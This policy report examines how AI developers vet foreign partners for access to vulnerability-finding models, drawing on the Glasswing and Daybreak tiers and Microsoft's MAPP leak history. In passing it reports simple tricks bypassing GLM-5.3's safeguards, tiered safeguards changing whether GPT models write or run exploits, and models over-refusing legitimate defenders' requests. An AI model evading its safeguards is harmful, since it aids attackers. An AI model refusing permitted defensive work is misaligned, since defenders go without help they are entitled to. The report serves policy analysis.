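# Vetting Foreign Organizations for Early Access to AI Models That Find Software Vulnerabilities

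## What is being shared, and what can go wrong when a foreign partner gets it?

Some AI models can now find security flaws in large bodies of code and write working attacks that exploit them, with little human help. A model that helps a software company repair its product would also help a criminal break into its customers' systems. In April 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, responded to this risk with Project Glasswing, which gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to about 50 organizations that build or maintain widely used software. OpenAI, another American developer, also runs a trusted access programme, as such schemes are known. The roughly 150 organizations that joined Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Developers must therefore decide which foreign organizations to trust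 and how much access to give them.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

In an invented example, two volunteers maintain a small piece of open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse) that opens X-ray images. Dozens of manufacturers have built it into the viewers they sell to hospitals. Every image file begins with a number that gives the amount of picture data that follows, and the code does not check whether that number is correct. If a file contains more data than the number indicates, the code writes the excess into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can make the viewer run the attacker's own commands.

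The unchecked number is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do something the software's owner did not intend to allow. An image file built to take over the viewer is an exploit. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the volunteers have no fix for it, usually because they don't know about it.

In March a researcher notices the flaw. She makes a file that only crashes the viewer, known as proof-of-concept code, and sends it privately to the volunteers along with the date she will publish. This process is called coordinated disclosure. The volunteers warn a few manufacturers so that they can prepare updates, and the period when only these parties know about the flaw is called the embargo. In April the volunteers release a corrected version, the patch. The hospitals remain exposed until each manufacturer builds the patch into its viewer and tests it, and each hospital installs the update. Suppose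 the slowest hospital installs it in September.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, calls the time between a fix's release and its installation the "patch gap". This time is dangerous because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see which check was missing. AI models make that comparison so quickly that Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, treats the delay between a patch and the first attack as zero. She calls this a reasonable though imperfect model of what attackers do.

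Embargoes are getting shorter for a related reason. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so nobody can count on keeping it private for months. The custom was to allow about 90 days from report to publication. Project Zero will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest. A 30-day embargo leaves hardly any time to investigate a foreign company after a flaw is found in its product, so the company has to be vetted beforehand.

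### Finding flaws is the easy part

The search for that unchecked number is the same whatever the searcher's motives. The volunteers and an attacker both need to know where the flaw is and whether an outsider can reach it. In June 2026 this ambiguity caused a public row. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5, the version of Anthropic's newest model meant for the general public, to identify several vulnerabilities and in one case to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government responded with export controls. Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the work was routine defence and that weaker models could do it too. It will always be hard to tell defenders from attackers by filtering the content of requests, and Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless. A developer that wants defenders to have the model's full ability must therefore also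 consider who is asking.

The chosen defenders get a head start, which is the time they have a capability before attackers can obtain an equivalent. Suppose criminals get a model as good as the X-ray researcher's in August. Hospitals that updated in May have benefited from the head start, but a hospital that waits until September gains nothing and may be slightly worse off, since attackers can learn from the patch where to look.

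Language models have become much better at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that they found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Within weeks of Glasswing's launch, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades, according to a May update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outsiders cannot check most of that total. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reported finding 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla reported finding and fixing 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Claude model had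 found 22 in two weeks.

Fixes are another matter. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, and Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of what became of the findings. On 2 November 2026 it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
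| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, reads the record more harshly. It counts findings by their status in the ledger behind the dashboard. Only 217 were marked "fixed", while another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked fixed, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total between early September and early November, but just 15 fixes to the ledger.

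The gap between 217 and 629 comes mostly from different definitions. The larger number covers every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). The share of reported flaws with a fix is therefore about 4% or about 12%, depending on the definition, and both are low. Both may understate how well maintainers are coping, since some of the reports describe nothing that needs fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, in many cases because maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, found that 19 of 34 such reports described no vulnerability. Claude also overrates severity. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that, as of September, Claude had put 91.5% of the findings with both ratings in the top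 two severity grades, while maintainers had put 51.3% there.

VulnCheck also objects that attackers have used only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This objection is weaker than it looks, because there would also be few attacks if private reporting had worked.

More importantly, the ledger behind these figures leaves out the partners' repairs to their own products, which seem to go much faster. Companies using Claude Security, a scanning product built on a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this was fast largely because the companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes tend to wait for volunteers. This matters a good deal for choosing partners, because an organization that can change the code and get the update to its users will use early access to make them safer, while one that can only find flaws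 in other people's software will add to the reports waiting for a fix.

### How long the head start lasted

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic estimated that many other AI companies would have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. The first strong candidate appeared less than three months later. In mid-August the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 but held it back for two weeks because of its skill at hacking, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then let anyone download the model. In Anthropic's analysis of the release, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote, "Those models have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between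 64% and 100% of the time.

How closely GLM-5.3 matches the leading models depends on the test. It built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). It did less well on longer operations. When the security firm Irregular gave it thirteen simulated attacks with many stages, it completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's best result for any openly available model, but still short of the leaders (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). By 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited by Blanco. Public attribution is often slow, so this is mild reassurance at most.

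One rival thus caught up sooner than Anthropic had estimated. It is not yet clear whether "many" companies will do so by June 2027, but the trend suggests they will. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking skill, down from 6 to 10 months in its earlier measurements. Each new closed model brings a new head start, and Anthropic had already released a stronger successor, Mythos 5, in June. But Mythos Preview's head start lasted only about five months, from April to the end of August. A developer that took three months to review a foreign organization's application would have used up more than half of that time.

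### Weights, hosted access and findings

Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and make it stop refusing requests, and nobody can take the weights back. The licence permits all this, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the companies' most capable hacking models, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes.

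Glasswing partners never receive the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, they send requests to a model that runs on computers controlled by Anthropic or a large cloud company. Hosted access lets the developer study how a partner uses the model, block some requests, or end the arrangement in an afternoon. The developer can also offer the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, but the public gets Fable 5 with strong safeguards, while selected partners get Mythos 5 with fewer.

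A developer can also keep the model to itself and share only its findings. The maintainers of those 680 open-source projects received reports of flaws in their own code and could act on them without access to Mythos Preview. In one way, findings are the safest thing to share, because a report on the X-ray software is no help in attacking a bank. But a report on an unfixed flaw, with proof-of-concept code attached, gives the reader most of what an attack requires, and using it takes no skill with AI. The developer also can't withdraw a report after sharing it, as it could withdraw access to the model. Until Anthropic has told the maintainer about a flaw, its public ledger shows only a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding that allows a later check without revealing the finding itself. Anthropic withholds the project's name until the disclosure window closes.

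### What makes a partner foreign

Suppose a company that makes one of the hospital viewers applies to an American developer for access. It is registered in Ireland, run from Singapore, and mostly owned by an investment fund in Abu Dhabi. Its programmers work in Kraków, some of them are Indian citizens, and their requests would go through a data centre in Virginia. The company could be said to belong to at least five countries, and each connection raises a different concern. Registration affects which courts can enforce a contract against it. The headquarters matters because a government can pressure managers within its reach, and the owners matter because they can replace those managers. Some laws depend on the staff's citizenship. Where the model is used determines whose police could seize the machines, and here that means two places, since the programmers and the servers are on different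 continents.

The June 2026 controls were based on citizenship, barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 whether they were inside or outside the United States. This affected even an American company in Texas with one Canadian engineer. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

For judging organizations, it works better to define "foreign" more broadly, as based in or controlled from a country other than the developer's own. By this definition, the viewer company is foreign and the Texan company isn't. The Texan company's Canadian engineer raises a narrower question about one person.

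### Five routes to harm

Once a foreign organization has access, things can go wrong in several ways.

- The partner misuses the model. It joins to protect its own products, then searches other people's software and uses or sells what it finds.
- An employee or a supplier leaks a report, an exploit or a password. Microsoft came to suspect a leak of this sort among security firms that it told about flaws early.
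- A government compels the partner to hand over what it has learned, or to let officials use its access. It may also forbid the partner to tell the developer.
- An intruder takes over the partner's account. The partner has done nothing dishonest, and to the developer the intruder's requests look like those of a trusted customer.
- Someone collects the model's answers in bulk and uses them to train a rival model. This takes hosted access, because a handful of flaw reports would teach another model very little.

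Four of these can happen just as well with a domestic partner. Distance mainly makes them harder to investigate and punish. Compulsion is different because the partner's country determines which government can compel it, and even an honest partner with excellent security may have no lawful way to refuse.

The routes will not all stay equally serious. The first criterion in Anthropic's proposed scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards is how far a trick takes the user beyond existing tools, and the same criterion applies to partners. Because GLM-5.3 is free to download, a partner that abused Mythos Preview would gain only what that model can do beyond GLM-5.3. A leaked vulnerability report would remain serious because it spares the attacker the search altogether. By VulnCheck's count, the ledger showed no fix for 4,866 reports in November.

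## How do AI developers choose their partners now?

In April 2026, Anthropic picked about 50 organizations itself, while OpenAI invited any defender who could prove their identity and purpose to apply. Each of these American developers has since adopted part of the other's approach. Both now offer a lower level of access to applicants who pass verification, and both decide case by case who gets the most powerful tools, using criteria they mostly don't disclose. The test a foreign organization faces therefore depends on the level of access it requests.

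### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with companies whose software is used nearly everywhere. The eleven launch partners named in Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* include Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports widely used open-source projects. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, so price probably deterred few early partners.

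The June expansion was more international and added more organizations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic said it chose partners based on the damage a successful attack would do. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

That figure depends on the number of people who rely on the code, who can far outnumber the partner's own customers. Suppose 40 manufacturers use the volunteers' X-ray software, and each sells viewers to hospitals that treat three million people a year. A flaw in one manufacturer's own code would affect three million patients, but a flaw in the shared software would affect 120 million. By this measure, the two volunteers matter more than any of the companies that use their work. Anthropic did not explain how it made its estimates or what else it considered.

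NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Neither mainly makes software, so Anthropic must have considered something other than the software an organization makes.

Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. The June announcement did not describe those requirements or offer a way to apply. A foreign company that thought its code was important enough to qualify could not tell what to prepare or whether Anthropic had considered it.

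### The rules for Mythos 5.2

In October, Anthropic reorganized its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security professionals a single level of access to less capable models. The program now has three tiers and includes the Mythos models. Security teams that want Mythos 5.2, released in November, must apply through the program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The lowest tier, Defense Access, is open to individuals as well as organizations, so the two X-ray volunteers could apply. It covers work such as analysing malicious software and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access is for organizations whose staff attack systems, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Up to 75 people in each organization can use it, including to develop exploits. Specialized Access, for up to 25 people, covers authorized attacks on systems such as power grids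 and the networks that move money between banks. An applicant has to show that it is allowed to test such systems and that Red Team Access would not let it do the work. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires more evidence from applicants at higher tiers. Every organization gives its legal name, address and business registration number and describes its security work. The person applying shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says an outside company, Persona, collects and holds those images.

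For Red Team Access, a security-testing firm must also prove that it does this work professionally. It can do so with a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, or with membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. A smaller firm without such proof can instead show:

- a business registration at least a year old,
- public information about its testing services,
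- two testers with recognized qualifications, and
- a recent test report, contract or client reference.

Anthropic asks organizations to attest that they have certain security controls, such as background checks for the two higher tiers. An attestation gives Anthropic grounds to remove a partner who lied, but it is weaker evidence than an inspection.

The viewer company from the previous section, with its Irish registration, Singapore managers and Abu Dhabi owner, would find the paperwork easy. It wants to test its own product, which every tier allows as internal use. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is now slowing Red Team decisions. If an applicant for a higher tier qualifies for a lower one, it gets the lower tier while it waits, so a slow review does not use up its whole head start.

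The company's foreign ties are harder to assess in advance. In October, Anthropic listed reasons why an organization might not get access. One concerned the environment in which the organization operates: its laws and regulations, and the risk that someone would divert the capabilities elsewhere or compel access. Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. By 2 December the list was no longer on the programme's page. Anthropic may well still apply the same reasons, but applicants would not learn of them from the current rules.

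Even the October list named no countries and did not specify whose "environment" counts. Anthropic might find Irish law reassuring but the owner in Abu Dhabi worrying, and the list gave no way to tell which would matter more.

For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every application "in collaboration with the US government". It has not said publicly whether officials can veto an applicant or only advise. In October it said it was working with the government to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and abroad. That suggests the government has some say over which foreign organizations can reach this top tier, which is unsurprising after the June export controls. Existing Glasswing members, which Anthropic had picked for their importance, moved into the tier without needing new approval for current models.

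Google and Microsoft are Glasswing partners and sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, but their cloud customers still have to apply to Anthropic for reduced safeguards. These arrangements don't show how either company chooses partners for its own models.

### OpenAI's path to Daybreak

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* set out a plan to check users' identity and loosen safeguards for people the company trusted, because developers can rarely tell defenders from attackers by their requests alone. OpenAI also expected many other developers to offer capable models soon, some free to download, and wanted defenders to get started first.

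In April OpenAI added a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," OpenAI's Fouad Matin told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. But OpenAI still limited the new model at first to security vendors, organizations and researchers it had vetted. In May it gave the next model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure, a choice much like Anthropic's.

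OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a demonstration in which writing an exploit and using it on a live system required different approvals. Asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a server on which to test it, but refused to run the attack against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to run it.

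OpenAI introduced its present tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that AI models had been refusing requests from many defenders. Blue removed an outer layer of filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading general model at the time. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer requests.

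OpenAI tested the models on advanced requests, such as getting around a login or linking several exploits together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed the test and chose requests that its general model tends to refuse, so the figures are weak evidence about everyday defence. But they show that a foreign firm admitted only to Blue would have had almost none of the programme's attack-testing ability.

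Blue now reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but an organization needs Red for the same effect on the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber requires its own approval on top of Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

OpenAI says it considers identity and trust verification, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last factor resembles Glasswing's test of importance, although OpenAI gives no threshold. Buying other OpenAI services does not guarantee approval.

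Organizations also accept contract terms. OpenAI's terms are in English, although its application form is available in Lithuanian as *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*. A customer must keep the information on its form up to date, may not share access without OpenAI's consent, and may not use the service to help any sanctioned entity. If a customer's breach of the terms harms someone else, the customer must cover OpenAI's resulting costs, without the usual limit on liability. How well this deters foreign customers depends on whether OpenAI could enforce it in their courts.

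OpenAI says Daybreak is not available in every region but does not list the excluded ones, so a form in Lithuanian does not prove that Lithuanian companies can join. When an applicant fails verification, OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule the result or explain the checks behind it. A firm in an excluded country could have excellent credentials that no one ever reviews.

### Governments as applicants

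OpenAI began by treating governments much like other customers. In April it briefed officials from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An unnamed source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as companies (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026).

Nationality soon became more prominent. On 30 April OpenAI published a plan that referred to the "US and its allies" but did not specify which governments would join, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. DigitalToday reported that in May OpenAI named South Korea and Japan as the first Asian partners in a separate government programme, after the United States and Canada. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had enough computing capacity to offer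 broader access than Glasswing.

American public bodies have an easier route. OpenAI has promised to approve every verified government body in the United States for Daybreak Blue, from federal agencies to local and tribal governments. A town water department in Ohio can therefore expect access once it proves its identity, while one in Portugal has to apply and wait for OpenAI to decide.

The government programme is also narrow. Contractors and security vendors may use it only to support government work that OpenAI has approved, not for their own general security. A Korean defence manufacturer, for example, could not use its government's membership to scan its own commercial products.

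### Getting the results without the model

An organization that fails these checks may still benefit from the models indirectly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harmful work. The risk is much lower if the user receives only a particular result, such as a suggested patch. Anthropic therefore let business customers of Claude Security use Mythos 5 to scan their own code, but not give the model other instructions.

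Both developers also approve security firms to use their models on behalf of customers. Anthropic requires the firm's staff to operate the model and review the results, and the customer never sees the raw output. OpenAI's partners include Capgemini in France and NCC Group in Britain, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). These firms keep control of the access while serving organizations around the world.

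This could suit the viewer company well, because it could hire an approved security firm to test its software, and the developer would not have to decide how much to worry about the company's owner in Abu Dhabi. But the firm's report could describe unfixed flaws in software that hospitals use, and anyone at the viewer company could leak it. The arrangement also moves part of the vetting to the security firm, which earns money from accepting customers.

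### Which criteria are public

The table sets out the main forms of direct access. OpenAI publishes the same four factors for both Daybreak tiers.

| Access | Who can get it | Main published test | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to June | Organizations chosen by Anthropic | Harm from an attack on the partner's code | Use of Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Identity and description of work | Malware analysis, checking of flaws |
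| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations | Proof of professional security testing | Exploit development, authorized attacks |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations | Authority to test critical systems; review with the US government | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | The four factors | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some older models |
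| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | The four factors | GPT-5.6-Cyber, fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Organizations with Red | Separate approval, criteria unpublished | Use of GPT-6 Cyber |

Anthropic is more open than OpenAI about which documents applicants need. A testing firm in Nairobi, for example, can read exactly which certificates and references to collect before it applies for Red Team Access. It can learn much less about what to prepare from OpenAI's four factors.

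Both companies are vague about nationality. Neither programme's rules list eligible countries or explain how the developer weighs foreign ownership against registration in a trustworthy country. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a precise ownership rule would show a hostile applicant how to arrange its shares to pass. That argument does not apply to a list of excluded countries, because applicants would discover their exclusion anyway and a list would save them the trouble of applying.

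### Choosing by importance or by verification

The case for choosing partners by importance is that the head start is short, and one repair to a widely used program protects more people than a thousand repairs to obscure ones. The first few partners bring the biggest gains, while each additional partner adds another chance of a leak. Suppose each partner has a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 40% with 50 partners and about 87% with 200. The real probabilities are unknown, but a developer needs a good reason to add the 200th partner.

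This approach disadvantages small countries. A flaw in software used only in Norway's hospitals could not directly affect 100 million people, because Norway has fewer than six million. Only about sixteen countries have populations above 100 million. Anthropic applied its estimate to most partners, so it may have made exceptions, but a strict threshold would favour global suppliers over the organizations that keep a small country running. It would also favour companies that an American developer probably already knows, such as Cisco, over those it probably doesn't, such as the firm that runs Slovenia's electronic prescriptions.

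An important organization is also not necessarily trustworthy. A state-owned telephone company with 200 million customers would easily pass a test of importance, but its government might be able to demand everything the company learned. Anthropic therefore needs its separate security requirements, which were the part of Glasswing that it did not publish.

Verification is more practical than invitation when many defenders need access. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Glasswing announced about 200 partners in its first two months. At that rate, it would take more than 80 years to reach 100,000. With an open application process, a developer can also find useful defenders it has never heard of, including volunteers whose code is used in thousands of products.

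For the lower tiers, admitting everyone who passes a reasonable check seems right. Some dishonest applicants will get through, but they gain less from Defense Access or Daybreak Blue than from the higher tiers, and anyone can now download GLM-5.3. It is a poor rule for the most powerful tools, because one bad partner could do far more damage with them, and neither developer uses it for those tools.

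Anthropic's evidence requirements are biased towards American and British applicants, though probably only modestly. Among the accreditations it accepts from testing firms, CHECK is a British government scheme and FedRAMP an American one, and a firm in Brazil is unlikely to have either. But that firm can offer a CVE credit or FIRST membership instead. Anthropic also accepts a full, dated document when no public link exists, which helps firms in countries without good online registers.

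Automated checks let a developer admit thousands of people quickly, but these can include the wrong people if the checks are faulty. OpenAI had to remove some individuals from Daybreak Blue and ask them to apply again after it found a technical fault in its verification process. It has not said how many people were affected or whether any of them misused their access.

Even a perfect check of passports and company registers would not show what a company with early access would do if a government ordered it to hand over an unfixed flaw. Anthropic's October list addressed that risk directly. OpenAI's "risk considerations" may include it too, but the phrase is too broad for an applicant to tell.

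## What happened when Microsoft shared flaws with security firms early?

Since 2008, Microsoft has described flaws in its products to outside security firms shortly before fixing them. Many of these firms are foreign, and at least a dozen are Chinese. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) shares information about flaws rather than a model that finds them, but it is the closest precedent with a long record. Microsoft has publicly blamed one member for a leak. It also investigated members after two much larger attacks, in 2021 and 2025, but did not announce who, if anyone, was responsible.

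### What members get, and when

Microsoft releases most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. Attackers study these fixes, and when Microsoft (2008) announced MAPP, exploit code was sometimes appearing within hours of an update.

Suppose a hospital can't restart its Windows computers until the weekend. If its antivirus supplier learns about a flaw on Monday, the supplier can write a signature, a rule that detects attempts to exploit the flaw, and send it by Tuesday. This gives the hospital some protection until it installs the fix. Microsoft (2010) cited one member that said the risk of attack fell by over 75% in some cases. That is one company's figure for its better cases, so the average benefit was probably smaller.

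When Microsoft launched the program, the journalist Ryan Naraine, who writes the newsletter Security Conversations, argued with a Microsoft manager about the danger. He worried that a rogue employee at a member firm would have access to what amounted to zero-days.

To join, a firm must sign a non-disclosure agreement, sell security products that protect Microsoft's customers, and write its own signatures. It must also show that it can keep Microsoft's data safe, and it may not make or sell tools for attacking networks. Members receive technical details and sometimes proof-of-concept code, which they can use to test whether a signature works. Under Microsoft's published rules, members must report after 10 days on the quality of the information and after 30 days on which flaws they built protections for. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that don't meet its requirements. This rule is sensible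 for any early access programme, because sharing information with a member that protects nobody adds risk without any benefit.

For years, new MAPP members got information about flaws 24 hours before Patch Tuesday, and experienced members could qualify to get it five days before. A small invited group that tested Microsoft's guidance sometimes got the information weeks ahead, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral in April 2021. MAPP then had 81 members, from countries including the United States, Israel, Russia, China, Japan and India.

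### The leaked packet of 2012

On 13 March 2012 Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from a distance. Two days later, code that could crash unpatched computers was on the internet. Writing for Microsoft, Wee (2012) acknowledged in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* that the code appeared to match information the company had given MAPP members.

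Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had found the flaw, had better evidence. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Windows RDP Exploit Code Leak* (2012) reported that he recognized a data packet in the code as his own, though he had not published it. He thought the rest of the code looked like something Microsoft had written for internal tests. He thought the code had probably leaked on its way to the partners, but he told Dark Reading that a Microsoft employee could also have been the source.

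Microsoft announced in May that it had removed Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, from the programme for breaching its non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) also mentioned stronger controls, but did not describe them or explain how the breach happened or whether it was deliberate.

The known damage was small. The fix was already out, and Microsoft knew of no public code that let an attacker do more than crash a machine. But a member able to leak the code on Thursday could have done so on Monday, before any customer had the fix. Microsoft was also lucky that someone posted the code where Auriemma could see it. If a member had quietly passed it to one intelligence service, he would have had no public copy to recognize.

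### The Exchange inquiry

In early 2021 attackers broke into more than 60,000 email systems that ran Microsoft Exchange. Microsoft blamed Hafnium, its name for a group of hackers backed by the Chinese state. Microsoft had told MAPP's top tier about a critical flaw in Exchange around 18 February. Much of the hacking took place on the last weekend of February, before Microsoft released the fix on 2 March.

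The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zero Day's *Sanctioned Firm Accused of Helping Russian Intelligence*, reported that some tools from a second wave of attacks, which began around 28 February, looked like proof-of-concept code Microsoft had sent to partners on 23 February. The similarity is better evidence of a leak than timing alone, though people who write exploits for the same flaw often produce similar code. It also concerns only the second wave, so a leak in late February would more easily explain how the attacks spread than how they began.

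Microsoft's inquiry focused on at least two Chinese companies, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Four members said they had given Microsoft detailed logs of their network activity, some of them without being asked. Microsoft never confirmed what it found. It was also considering watermarks, which are small differences hidden in the code it sends out that can help trace a leaked copy. Microsoft had used watermarks before, but Bloomberg could not establish whether the February code contained any.

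Microsoft had reasons to keep its Chinese members, and Bloomberg's sources thought it was unlikely to expel them. Members send Microsoft information about attacks they see, and Chester Wisniewski of the security firm Sophos said Microsoft would lose some of its intelligence if it removed companies from unfriendly countries. Robert Potter, who ran a firm advising the American and Australian governments, pointed to a financial motive. China accounted for about 2% of Microsoft's sales, or $2.9 billion a year. AI developers that want foreign customers have the same conflict of interest when they vet foreign partners.

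### Removed for something else

Microsoft removed another Chinese member, Qihoo 360, in 2020, a year after naming it one of the programme's top three contributors. Three people told Bloomberg that Microsoft removed the company because the US government had placed export controls on it.

The Russian firm Positive Technologies lost its place in MAPP in a similar way. On 15 April 2021 the US Treasury sanctioned it for allegedly helping Russian intelligence agencies hack foreign targets. Redmondmag's *Sanctions for Russian Spying* (2021) reported that Microsoft said it would comply. Positive Technologies called the accusations groundless, and nobody had suggested that it misused the information Microsoft shared with it.

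Positive Technologies' public record made it look like an ideal member. It had more than 2,000 customers in 30 countries, and it reported that in 2018 it published data on 46 security flaws, 30 of them high-risk, in products from companies such as Cisco and Siemens. Anthropic accepts one recent credit in the CVE catalogue as sufficient evidence that a testing firm is professional, and Positive Technologies could presumably have shown dozens. But a good record of reporting flaws is stronger evidence of a company's skill than of what it does with the flaws it doesn't report.

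An Atlantic Council report describes a Russian security firm, code-named ENFER, that sold ordinary security services while building attack tools for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Zero Day's reporting strongly suggests that ENFER is Positive Technologies. The FSB allegedly kept the firm's staff cooperative partly by threatening their families. If so, a non-disclosure agreement with an American company would have done very little to restrain them.

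In both cases Microsoft acted after the US government did, which made each decision simple. The removals therefore don't show how well Microsoft could detect such a member itself.

### ToolShell

The 2025 attacks exploited flaws in SharePoint, which organizations use to store and share documents. Only organizations that ran SharePoint on their own servers were at risk, as Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) explained. "ToolShell" is the name for an attack that combines two of the flaws, one to get past the login and one to run commands on the server. The sequence was as follows:

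- In May the Vietnamese researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa used the attack at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin, and won $100,000. The details stayed private.
- On 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, Microsoft notified MAPP members. These dates come from Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, according to BornCity's *Microsoft investigates whether SharePoint 0-day was leaked to hackers in advance* (2025).
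- On 7 July someone tried the attack on a major Western government. The security firm Check Point observed this attempt, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft pins on-prem SharePoint attacks on Chinese threat actors* reported.
- On 8 July Microsoft released its fix, which turned out to be incomplete.
- On 17 July a new variant was in use, the earliest exploitation confirmed in Sophos' *SharePoint ToolShell vulnerabilities being exploited in the wild* (2025).
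- On 20 July Microsoft issued an emergency update.

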